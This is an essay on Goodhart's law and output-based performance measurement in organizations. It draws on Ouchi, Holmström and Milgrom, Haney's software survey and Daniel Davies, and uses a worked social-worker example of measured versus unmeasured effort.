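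Some results are hard to measure. Manheim's example is education, where people want schools to produce informed citizens, curious minds and employable graduates. These goals take years to show results and sometimes conflict. Yet *Dysfunctionality in Performance Measurement When Outputs are Difficult to Measure* (2005) notes that organizations often measure outputs that nobody can measure precisely. This fits the explanation from legitimacy and Kerr's view that managers are fascinated by numbers equally well.

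People can attach rewards to a measure designed for something else. Manheim describes a reading check for first-year pupils in British schools that was developed to find children at risk of falling behind, but soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. Such cases don't show how often this happens.

There is more evidence that people respond once rewards are tied to a measure. *Organizational control and project performance* cites studies by Bevan and Hood and by Heinrich in which relying too much on outcome control led people to game the measures and misrepresent performance. A summary on the Management And Accounting Web of V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article on performance measures describes a subtler response, in which people under pressure to improve in one area cut effort in another. Ridgway considered combining several measures into one weighted score to reduce this, but such a score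 can't protect work it doesn't measure. Research on organizational control often takes the response for granted. Sihag and Rijsdijk write that when organizations use controls inappropriately, employees "are assumed" to favor their own interests.

Ouchi's 1979 warning is the closest source on the damage to the organization's goal. He wrote that where goals are ambiguous and nobody knows quite what works, measurement can't be reliable or precise, and a control system based on it is likely to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". He expected this to lead eventually to organizational decline.

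Ouchi preferred clan control where output measures fit poorly because he thought an organization that judges people by their values can tolerate very different ways of working, and so encourages experiment. A narrow measure, which rewards one way of working, would discourage experiment even if nobody cheated. This goes beyond the usual reading of Goodhart's law, in which the damage comes from people exploiting the measure.

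Ouchi argued for the warning without data, and some evidence goes against it. *Organizational control and project performance* reports that Cardinal (2001) found that output control enhanced innovation in research and development, where it is inadvisable under Ouchi's framework. Perhaps the measures in those laboratories were better than Ouchi imagined, or perhaps even a rough target helps researchers finish things. In either case, poor measurability alone doesn't guarantee harm.

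### A worked example

Suppose a social worker has ten hours to divide between visiting families and following up on what they need. The agency counts visits, which take an hour each, but not follow-up. Let *m* be the hours spent on visits (measured) and *u* the hours spent on follow-up (unmeasured). The value to the families is *m* × *u*, because neither achieves anything without the other.

The social worker first splits the time equally, which gives a value of 5 × 5 = 25. When the agency starts to base raises on visits, the social worker switches to eight hours of visits and two of follow-up. The measure rises by 60 percent, but the value falls to 8 × 2 = 16.

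Visits may have looked like an excellent measure before the agency rewarded them. As long as everyone splits their time equally, the value produced is the square of the number of visits. A social worker who works eight hours makes four visits and produces a value of 16, while one who works twelve makes six and produces 36. An executive who still trusted this pattern after the reward began would take eight visits to mean a value of 64, four times the true figure. The pattern is a statistical regularity in Goodhart's sense, and it collapses because the reward changes how people divide their time.

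The shift does harm only because the uncounted work is important. If the value were *m* alone, the same shift would raise it by 60 percent, as the measure showed.

The effect of pressure on a poor measure also depends on where people start. With ten hours available, the value equals 25 − (*m* − 5)², where *m* is the number of visits. Going from five visits to six lowers the value by only one point, while going from five to eight lowers it by nine. Someone who had been making only two visits would do more good by making five. Pressure can therefore help at first, and an agency that saw the early improvement might reasonably decide to push harder.

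The example leaves out luck. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* looks at the gap between a measure and the goal behind it, and finds that the law is very weak if the gaps follow a normal distribution. But if extreme gaps are common enough, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse results. A store that promoted the furniture buyer with record sales might then be promoting whoever happened to have a new housing estate nearby, even if no buyer had changed how they worked.

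### Measures kept for show

The argument fails if rewards never come to depend on the measure. In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, then carry on working without much regard to them, a pattern called decoupling. The social worker's agency might send its visit counts to the city council every year while supervisors went on judging staff by what they knew of the cases. The social worker could keep to five hours of each, and the count would do little harm beyond the time spent compiling it.

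Ouchi knew this work. He thanked Meyer in the 1979 article and cited Meyer and Rowan on ceremonial forms of control, such as the research laboratory's rituals.

Decoupling is a serious problem for the five-step argument, because the need for legitimate evidence is a reason to produce a figure but not to let it govern the work. A manager who knows that the figure is poor might prefer to keep it separate from the work. Manheim describes a case where promotions depend on metrics in theory, but managers apply the metrics selectively to justify decisions made on other grounds. That may be unfair, but it gives employees less reason to focus on improving their metrics.

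Still, decoupling is probably easier when the audience is outside the organization. A city council that receives an annual count doesn't set each social worker's pay, but a manager's superiors, the likely audience in the 1975 study, often decide on raises.

### Keeping incentives weak

Employers can also measure the work openly and attach little reward to the result. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* covers Goodhart's law alongside economists' work on "multitasking", or jobs that combine several tasks. In the standard treatment, a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the others, and a fixed wage may be better. On a fixed salary, the social worker gains nothing by making three more visits. The agency gives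 up any extra effort a bonus might have produced, but it avoids distorting the work.

Manheim similarly suggests that a company can use a measure to arrange mentoring instead of handing out bonuses. The company would ask employees who are doing well to mentor those who are falling behind.

Holmström and Milgrom explain what an employer should do when it knows what the measure leaves out and can set pay freely. A manager who has to justify decisions to someone else has less freedom. Equal pay may be hard to defend to an executive who wants good performance rewarded, and the manager still has to choose whom to promote. The need for evidence could therefore strengthen incentives in the work where Holmström and Milgrom would weaken them. This is an open question, because the legitimacy explanation covers why managers measure output but not how much pay depends on it.

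### More effort on software projects

A survey of software developers seems to contradict the idea that output control works badly where results are hard to measure. Haney (2009), in *Control of Information Systems Development*, collected matched answers from managers and team members on 36 projects. Outcome control was associated with more effort among people who thought their manager would struggle to measure their results, and with slightly less effort among people whose results were easy to measure. Haney had expected it to motivate the first group less than the second.

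Haney suggests that people who fear an inaccurate evaluation work harder to make their results obvious, or hope the manager will notice how hard they are working. If so, the finding is less reassuring than it looks, because some of the extra effort may go into getting the manager's attention.

The study's design also limits what we can conclude. Haney surveyed people once, after their projects had ended, and they rated their own effort. The analysis of individual effort included 70 people. "High" difficulty meant one standard deviation above the average, or about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is still below the midpoint. We can therefore learn little from the survey about work whose results are really hard to measure.

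The scales have problems too. After checking which answers went together, Haney dropped a question about judging people by whether they met the project's goals, however they did it, even though that is close to the definition of output control. The final scale included a question about the weight managers gave to "project-related behaviors", which he had written to measure behavior control. Two of the five questions on the difficulty of measuring outcomes were also originally about observing behavior.

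Even if the finding is right, more effort does not always produce more value. If a bonus led the social worker to work twelve hours, ten on visits and two on follow-up, the value would be 20, below the original 25. With eight hours on visits and four on follow-up, it would be 32, so extra effort can make up for the distortion if enough of it goes into the uncounted work. In Haney's data, teams that reported more effort had worse products and larger overruns, perhaps because troubled projects require more work.

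Another result from the same survey fits the five-step argument less well. Outcome control was associated with better products, as judged by quality, ease of use and whether they met users' needs. But this analysis covered only 35 projects, half the number Haney considered ideal, and the survey didn't include users or test whether the association held where results were hard to measure.

### Outputs and stand-ins

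Daniel Davies, in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, argues that Goodhart's law doesn't apply to outputs. If a vaccination program aims to reduce smallpox cases, the number of cases remains a good measure of its success. He says the law applies to intermediate measures, which people use because these usually correlate with the outcome they want. On this view, "teaching to the test" is a failure to test the right thing. Davies also points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which introduced modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets in general.

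In organization theory, "output measures" are often proxies, measured quantities that stand in for the thing one cares about. Managers file a furniture buyer's sales figures and a social worker's visits under output, but the figures are a proxy for good buying and the visits for help to families. If output measures always measured the output that the organization wanted, Davies's distinction would undermine the combined argument. The same distinction explains why the shift to eight visits is harmful when value is *m* × *u* and harmless when it is *m*.

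One of his readers objected that even smallpox cases are a less direct measure than they seem, because officials can count only the cases that someone detects and reports. A program could improve its figures by testing fewer people.

Davies's preferred solution is to agree with a unit on what it should produce and what resources it may use, and then leave it alone. This is pure output control, so it needs an output that people can specify and measure. He accepts that few managers can do this. For the rest, he recommends using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than to reward or punish. A manager who followed this advice would still need other evidence to justify a raise, such as a report from an investigator the executive trusts.
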